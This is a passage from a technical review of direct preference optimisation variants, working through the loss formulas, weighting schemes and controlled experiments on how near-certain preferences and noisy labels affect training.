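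The damping of easy pairs is much weaker than Rho states. One proposition in the paper gives the optimum as cΔ for every pair, which would be 1.6 at a gap of 9. But the cut-off at −T leaves dissenting votes on easy pairs with a weight of 1, and Rho's loss for those pairs has its minimum at Δ + log w. For positive gaps w is above ½, so the optimum falls by less than log 2, or 0.69. For very large gaps, the weight returns to 1 if c_min is above zero and approaches ½ if c_min is zero, rather than settling at a small value as Rho says.

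The cut-off is meant to keep training stable. It holds the weight below 2, and so the coefficient below 2β, whereas a dissenting label at a gap of 9 would otherwise have a weight of about 1,400. Rho also proves that the weight changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the gap, and uses this to limit how much errors in the reward model alter the loss. But the multiple can be large. With the values above, the weight on a dissenting label is 0.0045 at a gap of −6 and 1 at a gap of −7, so a modest error in the reward model can determine whether such a label counts fully or hardly at all.

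If each pair has one vote and the model can fit each pair separately, there is no dissenting vote to down-weight. The optimum is then infinite at every gap, and MADPO changes only how fast training approaches it.

### A separate or random β

SP2DPO gives each pair its own β, which He and colleagues compute before training. Three language models judge every pair under three different prompts, and report how large the difference is and how confident they are in the label, each from 0 to 1. The product of the two sets

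β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 × magnitude × confidence.

If the judge scores magnitude separately from confidence, the spelling mistake can get a small β_i even when the judge is certain. A confidence of 1 and a magnitude of 0.1 would give the mistake β_i = 0.057, while a clear safety failure with 0.9 for both would get 0.249. The safety pair's first update would then be 4.4 times as large.

But β_i is inside the sigmoid, so the order reverses as training continues. The two coefficients are equal at a margin of about 9.6, and beyond that the spelling pair's is larger. The safety pair reaches ρ = 0.99 at a margin of 18, and the spelling pair reaches it at 81. A loss weight would more reliably give important pairs more influence throughout training.

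Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat β as random and average over it:

−log E[σ(βh)].

All pairs share one distribution for β, either log-normal or gamma, and training adjusts its parameters along with the model. Imai and colleagues write that this automatically gives weakly expressed preferences less weight. But the loss doesn't contain p̂, so two pairs with the same margin get the same coefficient even if their preferences differ in strength.

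Averaging over β also slows saturation. Under the initial gamma distribution, with a mean of 0.12, the first update is the same as DPO's at β = 0.12. At a margin of 50, the coefficient is about five times DPO's because the smaller values of β haven't saturated yet. For a preference of 99%, the optimal margin is about 130, compared with 38 for DPO. These figures will shift as training changes the distribution. Once the model ranks most pairs as labelled, larger values of β lower the loss, so the distribution may drift upwards.

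### The formulas together

For methods that use a reward gap, the last column sets the gap equal to the log-odds of p̂, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. The number of pairs in a batch is n.

| Method | Input | Loss for one pair | Direction | As p̂ approaches one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | Soft label | −log σ((2p̂ − 1)βh) | Margin multiplier increases | Becomes DPO |
| CW-DPO | Soft label from a small model | −(2p̂ − 1) log σ(βh) | Loss weight increases | Becomes DPO |
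| Reward-weighted, one ordering | Reward gap | −(1 + λΔ/Δ̄) log σ(αm) | Loss weight increases | Weight approaches 1 + λn; target infinite |
| Reward-weighted, both orderings | Reward gap | The same, minus log σ(−αm) | Loss weight and target increase | Target approaches log(1 + λn)/α |
| M-DPO | Gap in preference level | −log(1 + e^(aΔ)) log σ(βh) | Loss weight increases | Weight and target infinite |
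| Offset | Strength rating | −log σ(βh − a) | Offset increases | Offset stays at its value for the top rating; target infinite |
| MADPO | Reward gap | −w(Δ) log σ(βh) | Optimal margin exaggerated below T, slightly reduced above | Weight approaches 1, or ½ if c_min = 0 |
| SP2DPO | Magnitude × confidence | −log σ(β_i h) | β increases | β_i is at most 0.3; target infinite for a hard label |
| MixDPO | None | −log E[σ(βh)] | None | Loss doesn't depend on p̂ |

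## Weights that respond to the model's current state

A weight fixed before training can't reflect what the model has since learned, so several methods recompute it from the model's own probabilities at every update or every few updates. Some give less weight to pairs that the model already ranks as labelled, which limits the saturation of ρ. Others give less weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, because those labels may be wrong. These aims conflict, since DPO learns most from the labels that the second group discounts.

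### From a smooth decline to a cut-off

DPO already contains a weight of this kind, the factor 1 − ρ, which falls as the model fits a pair but never reaches zero.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, replace the smooth decline with a cut-off. Their margin M is not the log-ratio margin h. It is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, with no reference model. The loss is

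L = max(0, γ − M).

The coefficient is 1 while M is below the threshold γ and 0 above it. At γ = 0.5, a pair drops out of training once the geometric mean probability of the chosen response's tokens exceeds 1.65 times that of the rejected response's tokens.

RePO is a limiting case of SimPO, an earlier reference-free variant of DPO that weights each pair by σ(β(γ − M)). As β grows, this sigmoid approaches the step function that RePO uses. SimPO's gradient also has a factor of β in front, so it matches RePO's only after being divided by β, which Adam roughly does. RePO++, a hybrid of the two, keeps the sigmoid weight when M is below the threshold and sets it to zero above. The table uses β = 10 and γ = 0.3, which Wu and colleagues chose for SimPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

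| M | SimPO | RePO | RePO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

With the cut-off, a hard label has a finite target, as it does under SLiC's ranking loss. The cut-off is active for much of training. In one run, the share of pairs above it rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400.

RePO does not account for how strong a preference is, even when the data contain that information. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar pairs, the 800 majority labels outweigh the other 200 while the margin is below γ. Above γ, only the 200 still affect the updates, and they lower the margin, so it settles at γ. It would also settle there if the labels split 600 to 400 or 990 to 10. RePO also has no term that measures movement from the starting model. If that model ranks a pair the wrong way round by a wide margin, the updates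 continue at full strength until the order has reversed, no matter how much the model has to change.

### Cooling the rejected response

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, work on models that take both images and text. They argue that 1 − ρ falls too slowly for rejected responses that are already fairly unlikely. With ρ between 0.8 and 0.99, the coefficient is still 0.2β to 0.01β, and they think these leftover updates concentrate probability on whatever response is already the most likely. Their method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a "cooling weight":

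w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor)/τ), with loss −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − wΔ⁻)).

Here ℓ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token under the current model, and τ (not the τ in Azar and colleagues' work) controls how sharply the weight changes. Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are log(π/π_ref) for the chosen and rejected responses, so h = Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. This method is called CW-DPO, but it is unrelated to the CW-DPO that takes its weights from a small language model.

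For example, with ℓ_floor = −4 and τ = 0.5, a plausible rejected response with an average log-probability of −1, or about 37% probability per token, has a weight of 0.998. A response exactly at the floor, with about 2% probability per token, has a weight of 0.5. The weight approaches zero only well below the floor, and is 0.02 at an average of −6.

The effect of cooling on the updates depends on how the response became unlikely. If it was at −6 from the start, perhaps because another model wrote it, then Δ⁻ = 0 and plain DPO would push it down with a coefficient of 0.5β. Cooling reduces that to 0.009β, as intended.

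Now suppose that training itself lowered the rejected response's probability. The table shows this for a 20-token rejected response that the reference model scores at −1, with β = 0.1 and the chosen response's probability unchanged. The coefficients are divided by β.

| Average log-probability | Cooling weight | Rejected, plain DPO | Rejected, cooled | Chosen, cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
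| −3 | 0.88 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| −4 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| −6 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.008 | 0.45 |

Plain DPO's updates have almost stopped by −4, because the large margin has saturated ρ. Cooling removes most of that margin from the loss, so ρ falls back towards one half and the updates resume. Most of the renewed push goes to the chosen response, which may be useful, but the rejected response is also pushed harder than under plain DPO. Cooling therefore suits rejected responses that were implausible from the outset, but it isn't needed for those that training has suppressed, because DPO's own factor already shrinks their updates.

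An earlier stage of supervised training includes a term meant to keep rejected responses from becoming too unlikely. As printed, the term is max(0, C − NLL), where NLL is the average negative log-likelihood of the rejected responses. This does the reverse, because it penalises the model when those responses are too likely.

### Capping the reward for suppression

In the bounded DPO of Cho and colleagues, the loss itself limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability with a mixture, λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref, where λ is between 0 and 1. If r is the rejected response's current probability divided by its reference probability, the margin becomes

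Δ⁺ − log(λr + 1 − λ).

Even at r = 0, the second term adds only −log(1 − λ), which is 0.69 when λ = ½. That is less than the 0.92 available from the chosen response in Cho and colleagues' earlier example.

Differentiating the new term shows that it contains a weight on the rejected response's log-probability gradient:

λr/(λr + 1 − λ).

With λ = ½, this weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.09 once the rejected response has lost 90% of its probability, and 0.01 once it has lost 99%. Unlike the cooling weight, it depends on how far the response has fallen from its reference probability, and it comes from differentiating the loss exactly. The change limits how much suppressing the rejected response can lower the loss, which is a better reason to expect an improvement than the one Cho and colleagues give. They present the change as a fix for the 1/π factor, but that factor mostly cancels in the parameter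 gradient.

The method also gives a lower bound on the probability of the chosen response. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the margin never falls below zero, so π(chosen) is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(chosen). With λ = ½, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability. The proof assumes a dataset with a single pair. In ordinary training, the average loss tends to fall, but the loss on any one pair can still rise above its starting value.

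Two earlier methods also protect the chosen response's probability. One adds the chosen response's negative log-likelihood to the DPO loss with a fixed multiplier. Cho and colleagues point out that at β = 0.1 and a multiplier of 1, the added term raises the chosen response's log-probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and its coefficient doesn't shrink during training. The other method, DPO-Positive, applies a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. Its loss can still approach zero solely by lowering the rejected response's probability.

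Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, redefine the margin so that neither response can supply it alone. The loss of their balanced preference optimisation is

−log σ(min(βΔ⁺, −αβΔ⁻)), with α between 0 and 1.

Each update raises only the chosen response's probability if that response has gained less than α times what the rejected one has lost, and otherwise lowers only the rejected one's. If the loss is below its starting value of log 2, the chosen response is therefore more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one is less likely. A low DPO loss doesn't guarantee both. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which a balanced margin of m means that the chosen response's probability is at least e^(m/β) times its reference value. Their theorem doesn't show that training will reach any such margin.

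A smaller α makes each step smaller, which the paper describes as reducing the penalty on rejected responses. But the rejected response's log-probability then has to fall further before training returns to the chosen response. With α = 0.3, the two sides balance when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen 3.3 times as far as the chosen one's has risen.

Both methods make the margin finite, because no probability can rise above one. They also prevent the model from fitting a fully certain label only by making the rejected response less likely. But they don't restore the influence of the KL penalty, because for a single hard-labelled pair, both losses are lowest when the model always produces the chosen response, whatever the value of β.

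### Weights that judge the label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label an unknown reliability w between 0 and 1. With probability w the label reports the true preference, and otherwise it reports the opposite. The model's probability for the recorded label is then

wρ + (1 − w)(1 − ρ).

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = ½ the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 the model trains on the reversed label.

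If each pair's weight w could be set freely, the easiest way to fit the data would be to treat every label the model contradicts as false. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for treating labels as unreliable. The penalty grows with −log w at first and then levels off, so it stays finite even when a label is fully reversed. Any label that matches the model's preference keeps a weight of exactly 1. Training alternates between updating the weights by a formula and updating the model with those weights. Because margins grow during training, the formula divides them by a robust measure of their spread across the dataset.

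With the settings that Luo and colleagues used for a language model, a label that the model contradicts by one such spread ends up with a weight of about 0.90. Two spreads give 0.64, and no contradiction brings the weight below about 0.54. These settings discount suspect labels without ever reversing them. Even a weight of 0.9 matters. If ρ = 0.1, plain DPO has a coefficient of 0.9β, and the weighted version has

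(2w − 1)ρ(1 − ρ)β / (wρ + (1 − w)(1 − ρ)) = 0.4β.

At w = 0.64 it is about 0.06β. Nothing changes for labels that agree with the model, so a hard label that the model has fitted still has an infinite target.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can achieve with one vote per pair. Even with a known preference probability and a 50% prior chance of a flip, the best test for a flipped label would be wrong with probability 1 − p*, where p* is the true probability that a vote favours the generally preferred response. The errors arise because a flipped label looks the same as a genuine minority vote, and at p* = 0.8 the test would be wrong one time in five. Identifying every flip among n pairs requires reward differences of about log n, which for 20,000 pairs means preference probabilities of around 99.995%.

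Their guarantee says that the estimated preferences point in the right direction and that nearly all flips are found as the dataset grows. It assumes that:

- rewards are linear in a fixed number of known features
- reward differences grow faster than log n, with few pairs close to a tie
- each label is either fully reliable or fully reversed
- the first fit, before any reweighting, already points in the right direction
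- the threshold for suspecting a label shrinks towards zero.

The proof covers a fixed number of rounds and doesn't show that more rounds improve the estimate. Its error bound at least triples with each round. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model settings fall outside the guarantee.

### A weight learned during training

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, multiply each pair's loss by

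σ(aβh + b),

where a small network computes a and b from the two responses' implicit rewards. When a is positive, labels that the model agrees with count for more. The method is called PACMR-DPO.

Its theory starts from a population of votes on each pair. Let η be the true share favouring the first response and q the share recorded after some labels have flipped. If votes for the first response have weight g₁ and votes for the second have weight g₂, the optimum is

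βh = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g₁/g₂).

The right ratio of weights therefore cancels the noise. For η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%, q is 0.74, and votes for the first response need 3.2 times the weight of votes for the second. Qu and colleagues prove that weights chosen to minimise the loss on clean labels would produce this ratio for every pair. The proof assumes unlimited data, a separate margin for each pair and preferences strictly between zero and one. It also assumes that a pair's true label doesn't affect whether the pair enters the training set or the clean set. With one recorded vote per pair, the target stays infinite under any positive loss weight.

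PACMR-DPO translates each prompt into Chinese and back, leaves the two responses unchanged, and checks whether the model still prefers the same one. Instead of a clean label, this check uses the model's own preference on the original prompt, provided the model's confidence is at least 60%. The method raises a pair's weight if a training step on that pair would also improve this consistency. It estimates that effect with little compute by comparing the pair's loss at two slightly shifted settings of the LoRA weights.

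The simplest version of the weight, with a = 1 and b = 0, is ρ. It shows why these methods treat the weight as a constant when they differentiate the loss. If the optimiser could also change the weight, it would minimise −ρ log ρ, which approaches zero as ρ approaches either 0 or 1. Whenever ρ was below about 0.37, training would push the model further against the label, because reducing the weight would lower the loss by more than the worse fit raised it. With the weight held constant, every update pushes the model towards the label, with a coefficient of βρ(1 − ρ).

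Zhang and colleagues likewise treat the cooling weight as locally constant in their derivation, so the rejected response keeps falling. In the 20-token example, the full derivative would stop lowering the rejected response at an average of about −3.35 and would raise it if it were below that value. RW-DPO fits its weights in a separate step and holds them fixed while it updates the model.

### When the model is confidently wrong

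If a model has learned something false, its predictions will disagree with the labels that could correct it, and a reliability weight will then discount those labels. Suppose hurried raters often choose the longer of two answers, even when it is worse. A model trained on their labels with DPO learns to favour length, so its predictions disagree with the correct labels on pairs where the shorter answer won. Reweighting then discounts those labels, which strengthens the mistake. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if labelling errors depend on features of the responses, a minority of wrong labels can turn the first fit in the wrong direction, and that RW-DPO will stay near that fit.

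The harm doesn't require any wrong labels. Return to the 800 labels against 200, and suppose that all of them are honest. Plain DPO stops at ρ = 0.8. With the weight ρ, the two groups push with

800ρ(1 − ρ)β against 200ρ(1 − ρ)β.

The majority labels outweigh the minority at every margin, so training pushes the model towards certainty. RW-DPO has a milder form of the same problem. If the weight on the 200 labels is 0.9, the balance point moves from 0.8 to 0.9, and below a weight of 5/6 there is no finite balance point. Reweighting that treats dissent as error can turn an ordinary split in opinion into a near-certain preference.

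A model can also fit a wrong label before any weight takes effect. Once its ranking matches that label, RW-DPO gives the label full weight. A reliability weight therefore works best in the middle of training, when the model has learned the general pattern but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions.

RW-DPO guards against learning reversed preferences mainly by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which trusts every label. The likelihood alone does not prevent reversal, because it stays the same if all the labels are reversed and each w is replaced with 1 − w. The penalty for unreliability then favours whichever solution reverses fewer labels. Starting from the DPO fit should work if errors are random and the features are symmetrically distributed, because such errors weaken the initial fit without changing its direction. It can fail if errors are systematic, such as a bias towards longer responses.

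The consistency check in PACMR-DPO uses some information from outside the labels, but it tests whether a preference is stable, not whether it is right. A model that favours long answers will favour the same answer after the prompt has been translated into Chinese and back, because neither answer has changed. Qu and colleagues tested the check on models trained with the original labels. At 60% confidence, the models' preferences matched those labels on 83% of the retained summary pairs and 76% of the retained dialogue pairs. Agreement would probably be lower for a model trained on noisy labels, which is the case the method is meant for. The check also blocks gradients through the model's own label, so the model can't become consistent simply by changing that label.

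Luo and colleagues describe several other compromises. ROPO can discard a suspect pair but never reverses its label, and it must keep a set amount of total weight. PLC-DPO treats each pair as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied, so it never fully accepts or rejects a label. FA-DPO estimates the chance that a label was flipped from recorded features of the comparison, which could catch a length bias if length is among those features and the model of errors is correct.

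The language-model studies of RW-DPO and PACMR-DPO both flip labels at random. This objection is easiest to answer when errors are random, so good results in these studies are weak evidence that the methods can handle systematic errors.

### Weights on single tokens

A rejected response usually contains many acceptable tokens, and an error may sit in only a few. Zhu and colleagues designed PORT to weight positions within a response. Their analysis bounds the error that flipped labels add to the gradient, and the weights that minimise the bound are proportional to

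exp(−λ × flip probability × gradient length),

where λ here sets how far the weights may depart from uniform. Flip probabilities are unknown and token gradients are expensive, so PORT substitutes a ranking. It ranks the log-probabilities of all tokens in the batch under the current model, then compares the token at each position of the chosen response with the token at the same position of the rejected one. A much higher rank for the rejected token marks the position as suspect. Like the other methods, PORT treats the resulting weights as constants in the gradient.

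This substitute is only loosely connected to the theory, because after two responses diverge, the tenth token of one has no particular relation to the tenth token of the other. The ranking also measures the model's disagreement with the label, so the same circularity occurs at the token level.

According to Zhu and colleagues, a small amount of reweighting is sure to help when raters are uncertain, provided they are less certain than the model. But the argument uses the model's margins in place of the true reward differences, which assumes that the model is already right. They expect the condition to hold early in training, but at the start ρ is 0.5 for every pair, so no rater who does better than chance can be less certain than the model.

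*GAW-PO* avoids the feedback by computing its token weights once, before preference training. For each rejected token, it takes the gradient of the token's log-probability and its inner product with two other gradients, one from the chosen response in the same pair and one averaged over all chosen responses. It keeps the larger of the two products, s. A large positive value means that penalising the token would also suppress something the chosen responses need, so the token gets a smaller weight:

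w = σ(−s/max|s|),

where the maximum is over the tokens of the same rejected response. This targets the overlap between gradients that can lower both responses' probabilities in DPO. The weights can't respond when training changes that overlap, and they take the label's direction as given, so a flipped label would protect the wrong tokens.

The formula also keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, because the ratio inside the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1. It therefore cuts the usual penalty by about a quarter even for a token that directly conflicts with the chosen response. The natural control would be to give every rejected token a weight of 0.5, to separate the effect of choosing the right tokens from the effect of penalising rejected responses less.

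## Controlled experiments with known preferences

Human preference data contain votes, not the probabilities behind them, so it's hard to tell whether near-certain preferences caused a training run to fail. In a controlled experiment, the experimenter chooses the preferences and can change one while holding the rest fixed. This can show that a near-certain preference is enough to cause a failure, but not how often the same conditions occur in real training.

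### Three actions and 18,000 steps

Azar and colleagues compared DPO with IPO on a bandit problem, which is a choice among a few fixed actions with no prompt. Their policy was a softmax over three adjustable numbers, one for each of the actions A, B and C. The first dataset held three hard labels: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They ran the experiment with ten seeds, training each run for 18,000 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, with nine comparisons drawn at random per step.

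DPO converged to always choosing A at every β tested, as expected from its infinite target. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. If the reference policy chooses A, B and C equally often, IPO's optimal policy chooses them 45%, 32% and 23% of the time at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% of the time at β = 0.1.

Azar and colleagues also mention a version in which C beats A, which would leave both methods at the reference policy, but they focus on the ordered version.

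"Every β" can only mean every moderate β. At β = 10, DPO would need βh = 46 to make A 99 times as likely as B, and the gradient coefficient at that point would be about 10⁻¹⁹. Adam adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator of its update, so gradients that small barely move the policy. The optimum is still deterministic, but a real run should stall well before reaching it.

The experiment also makes it easy for DPO to overfit. Each action has its own parameter, so the policy can fit each label exactly, and training uses each of the three labels about 54,000 times. A language model shares its weights across all pairs and may train on each pair only once. The bandit result therefore confirms the mathematics and shows that an ordinary optimiser can move the policy a long way towards the overfitted solution, but it doesn't show how close a typical language-model run gets.

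In a second test, one action never wins a comparison. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives that action's probability to zero at any β, while IPO lowers it gradually as β falls. They consider this case more common in real data, because a small dataset with many possible responses will include some that never win. When a dataset has one pair per prompt, no rejected response ever wins.

The dataset printed for this test can't produce the reported result. It contains only "A beat B" and "B beat A", so C never appears and neither loss has any gradient with respect to C's parameter. The second comparison is probably a misprint for "B beat C", which would also match the statement that the data never compare A with C. The claim follows from the DPO loss, so it doesn't depend on this run.

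### A fourth action and a disputed winner

The last bandit test uses four actions with known preference probabilities, and preferences among the first three form a cycle. The first action beats the second with probability 0.99, and the fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth action and DPO favours the first, and they attribute DPO's result to the 0.99 probability.

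This is hard to reproduce on paper. If all pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks actions by their average win rate:

| Action | Average win rate, counting itself as half a win | IPO share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 78% |

DPO also ranks the fourth action first, with a margin of about 8.5 over the first action, compared with 1.9 under IPO. The log-odds version of ΨPO does too, even though it gives the 0.99 much more influence than DPO does.

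The way the experiment sampled pairs may explain the difference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO's optimum is independent of the sampling distribution only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and the preferences in this experiment don't. If comparisons between the first two actions greatly outnumbered the others, DPO would narrowly favour the first action. The test is good evidence that DPO moves further from the reference than IPO at the same β, but weak evidence that a single near-certain preference makes DPO choose the wrong action.

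### How two preferences fix a third

In the bandit experiments, near-certain labels distort the policy on actions that appear in the data. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how such preferences affect a comparison that is missing from the data.

Suppose that a model prefers A to B with probability p and B to C with probability q, and that the data never compare A with C. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds add up:

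log(t/(1 − t)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(q/(1 − q)),

where t is the probability of preferring A to C. Solving for t gives

t = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The sensitivity of t to p is the derivative

dt/dp = q(1 − q) / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))² = t(1 − t) / (p(1 − p)).

In the last form, p(1 − p) becomes tiny as p approaches 0 or 1, so the slope can become very large and cause trouble unless t is also close to 0 or 1.

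| p (A over B) | q (B over C) | t (A over C) | Slope dt/dp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.11 |

In the third row, both A and C beat B 99% of the time. The order of A and C depends on a small difference between two large rewards, so a slight error in either reward can reverse it. In the last row, the two strong preferences point the same way, so a slight error does not reverse the third. Near-certain preferences therefore make the third sensitive to slight errors only when they nearly cancel.

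Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the slope has no upper limit in any model where the preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores and rises smoothly and symmetrically from 0 to 1. Replacing the logistic curve with another of this kind would therefore not remove the problem.

### The worked example, recomputed

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, the data give p = 0.99 and q = 0.02. Two models learn q exactly but miss p by 1% in opposite directions:

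| | p | q | t by the formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 49 |
| Second model | 0.9801 | 0.02 | 0.501 | 13 |

The paper gives the first model's t as 0.96 in one place and 0.95 in another. The correct value is 0.9951, as shown on Xu and Kankanhalli's conference poster. The formula gives 0.95 for p = 0.999, so the error may come from a missing 9. The corrected figure slightly strengthens their point, since changing p by two percentage points changes t by 49.

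Although p changes little, the odds rise from 49 to one to 9,999 to one, and the reward difference between A and B rises from 3.9 to 9.2, so the two models look very different when compared by reward.

Even so, training could easily produce both models. With a soft label of 0.99, the gradient coefficient for either model is only about 0.01β in absolute size, about a fiftieth of its size at the start, when ρ was 0.5. Training therefore pulls both models back towards 0.99 only weakly.

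Hard labels remove even that weak pull. Suppose A beat B once and C beat B once. The loss on each comparison approaches its minimum only as the margin goes to infinity, and the order of A and C depends on which margin has grown faster. If ρ is 0.999 for A over B and 0.99 for C over B, the model prefers A to C with probability 0.91. If the two values are swapped, the probability is 0.09. The data contain no evidence about whether A is better than C, so the length of the responses or the order of the batches could determine which one the model prefers.

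### How common the sensitive cases are

Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that if p and q were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope would exceed 2 for about 7% of combinations and 10 for about 0.3%. They describe these regions as not negligible, but real preferences are not spread evenly, so these shares are a poor guide to practice.

For more direct evidence, they ran two reward models on 8,552 response pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows the probability each model gave to the response the human rater chose.

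| Probability of the chosen response | Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | DeBERTa-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 42.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 18.4% | 14.8% |
| 0.99 and above | 21.0% | 2.0% |

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that strong preferences are not uncommon. But their evidence is the reward models' probabilities, not the raters' p*, and the two models differ tenfold in how often they reach 0.99 on the same pairs. Nemotron also looks overconfident about these raters. When it gave an answer at least a 95% probability of being preferred, the recorded choice contradicted it at least 26% of the time, compared with at most 5% for a calibrated model. The results show that model probabilities often saturate, but not that people are nearly unanimous that often.

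The spread of a reward model's scores partly explains the difference. If the scores are normally distributed, the Bradley–Terry model turns their differences into probabilities that cluster near 0 and 1 when the variance is above one, and around one half when it is smaller.

Xu and Kankanhalli also constructed a case in which sensitivity leads Nemotron to prefer a harmful answer. A user asks for a poison that would make someone ill. Nemotron prefers a safe response, a question about why the user wants to know, to a long, harmful answer with probability 0.9993. Adding a sentence of reluctance to the safe response lowers this to 0.982. Against a much shorter harmful answer, the probability is 0.95 for the original safe response but only 0.44 for the reluctant version.

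The four probabilities fit the formula closely. But the underlying fault is that the added sentence lowered the safe response's reward by about 3.3 units, for no obvious reason. Comparing it with a terrible answer hid that drop, because both versions beat the terrible answer almost every time. Xu and Kankanhalli searched for wordings with this property, so the example shows that such cases exist but not that they are common.

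### Dogs, cats and birds

Xu and Kankanhalli trained a language model on preferences they controlled, because a language model is not a Bradley–Terry model. Each training example contains a question about which of two animals the model prefers, with one answer marked as chosen and the opposite answer as rejected. The animals are a dog, a cat and a bird, in each of the six possible orders.

In every dataset, the first animal beats the second in 99% of the examples that compare them. The second beats the third in anywhere from 0% to 100% of their comparisons, varied across datasets in steps of 5 percentage points. No example compares the first with the third. Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on each dataset for one pass at β = 0.1, using three random seeds. They then asked each model 200 times about the first and third animals, and 200 times about the second and third.

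Comparatively small changes in the data moved the models from almost never choosing an animal to almost always choosing it. Models that agreed on one pair could differ greatly on the other. A second model, Zephyr-7B-alpha, behaved similarly. When Xu and Kankanhalli lowered the fixed preference from 0.99 to 0.5 for Llama, the model's preference on the untrained pair changed roughly in proportion to its preference between the second and third animals. This control is their best evidence that the strong preference matters.

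The match with the theory is looser than that makes it sound. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large changes fell outside the predicted sensitive regions, and suggest that biases in the language models or difficulties in optimisation were responsible. With the first preference at 0.99, the formula predicts the following for the untrained pair:

| Second animal over third | First animal over third |
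|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 |

Nearly all of the predicted change occurs in the first of the 20 steps, so the experiment can detect a jump there but not its shape. Bradley–Terry doesn't explain a jump anywhere else. The flat part of the curve does explain why models that agree about the first and third animals can differ about the second and third.

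The choice of β could also explain the unexpected jumps. Xu and Kankanhalli measured how often the model gave each answer, which is not the same as ρ. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum raises the odds in the data to the tenth power. With an even reference model, a preference of 0.4 for one animal in the data would lead the model to choose its rival 98% of the time, while a preference of 0.6 would lead the model to choose that animal 98% of the time. A fully trained model should therefore switch abruptly near 0.5, where Bradley–Terry isn't sensitive at all. One pass through the data may not have been enough to reach this optimum, but a run at β = 1 would help to separate the two explanations.

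The pairs are also linked less directly than in the theory. DPO's implicit reward depends on the prompt, and "a dog or a cat?" is a different prompt from "a dog or a bird?", so the loss does not make a preference in one constrain a preference in the other. If Llama behaves as though each animal had a single score, that comes from how it generalises. The experiment provides some evidence that Llama behaves this way, for short answers about three familiar animals.

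### Weaker preferences or longer rankings

Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off in which a developer can either represent near-certain preferences faithfully, which makes other predictions fragile, or weaken those preferences to gain robustness. They suggest that faithful representation may suit a model used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while weaker preferences may suit a general-purpose model.

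The slope formula shows what the second choice would buy. Since t(1 − t) is never more than ¼, keeping every probability between ε and 1 − ε limits the slope to

1 / (4ε(1 − ε)).

The limit on sensitivity is about 250 at ε = 0.001, 25 at ε = 0.01 and 2.8 at ε = 0.1. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 would therefore remove most of the sensitivity if the model fitted the smoothed labels. But it would also give a safety rule that 99.99% of people support the same target as a preference that 90% share.

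Xu and Kankanhalli also suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by picking the best response with probability proportional to e^(reward), then repeating this with the responses left. They prove that for any slope above one, the sensitive region is smaller for rankings of three or more responses than for pairs. At a slope of 10, it covers at most 0.17% of combinations, compared with 0.32% for pairs. Longer rankings shrink it further but cost more to collect.

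The theorem is about the probability of a complete ranking, so this comparison doesn't show that a model trained on rankings would make more stable choices between two responses. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that A ranks above C still depends only on their reward difference, through the same formula as in Bradley–Terry, so the pairwise sensitivity is unchanged for given rewards. A better argument for rankings is that they add information. A rater who ranks A, B and C has compared A with C directly, so the model doesn't have to infer that preference from comparisons of A with B and B with C.

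### Training on the model's own samples

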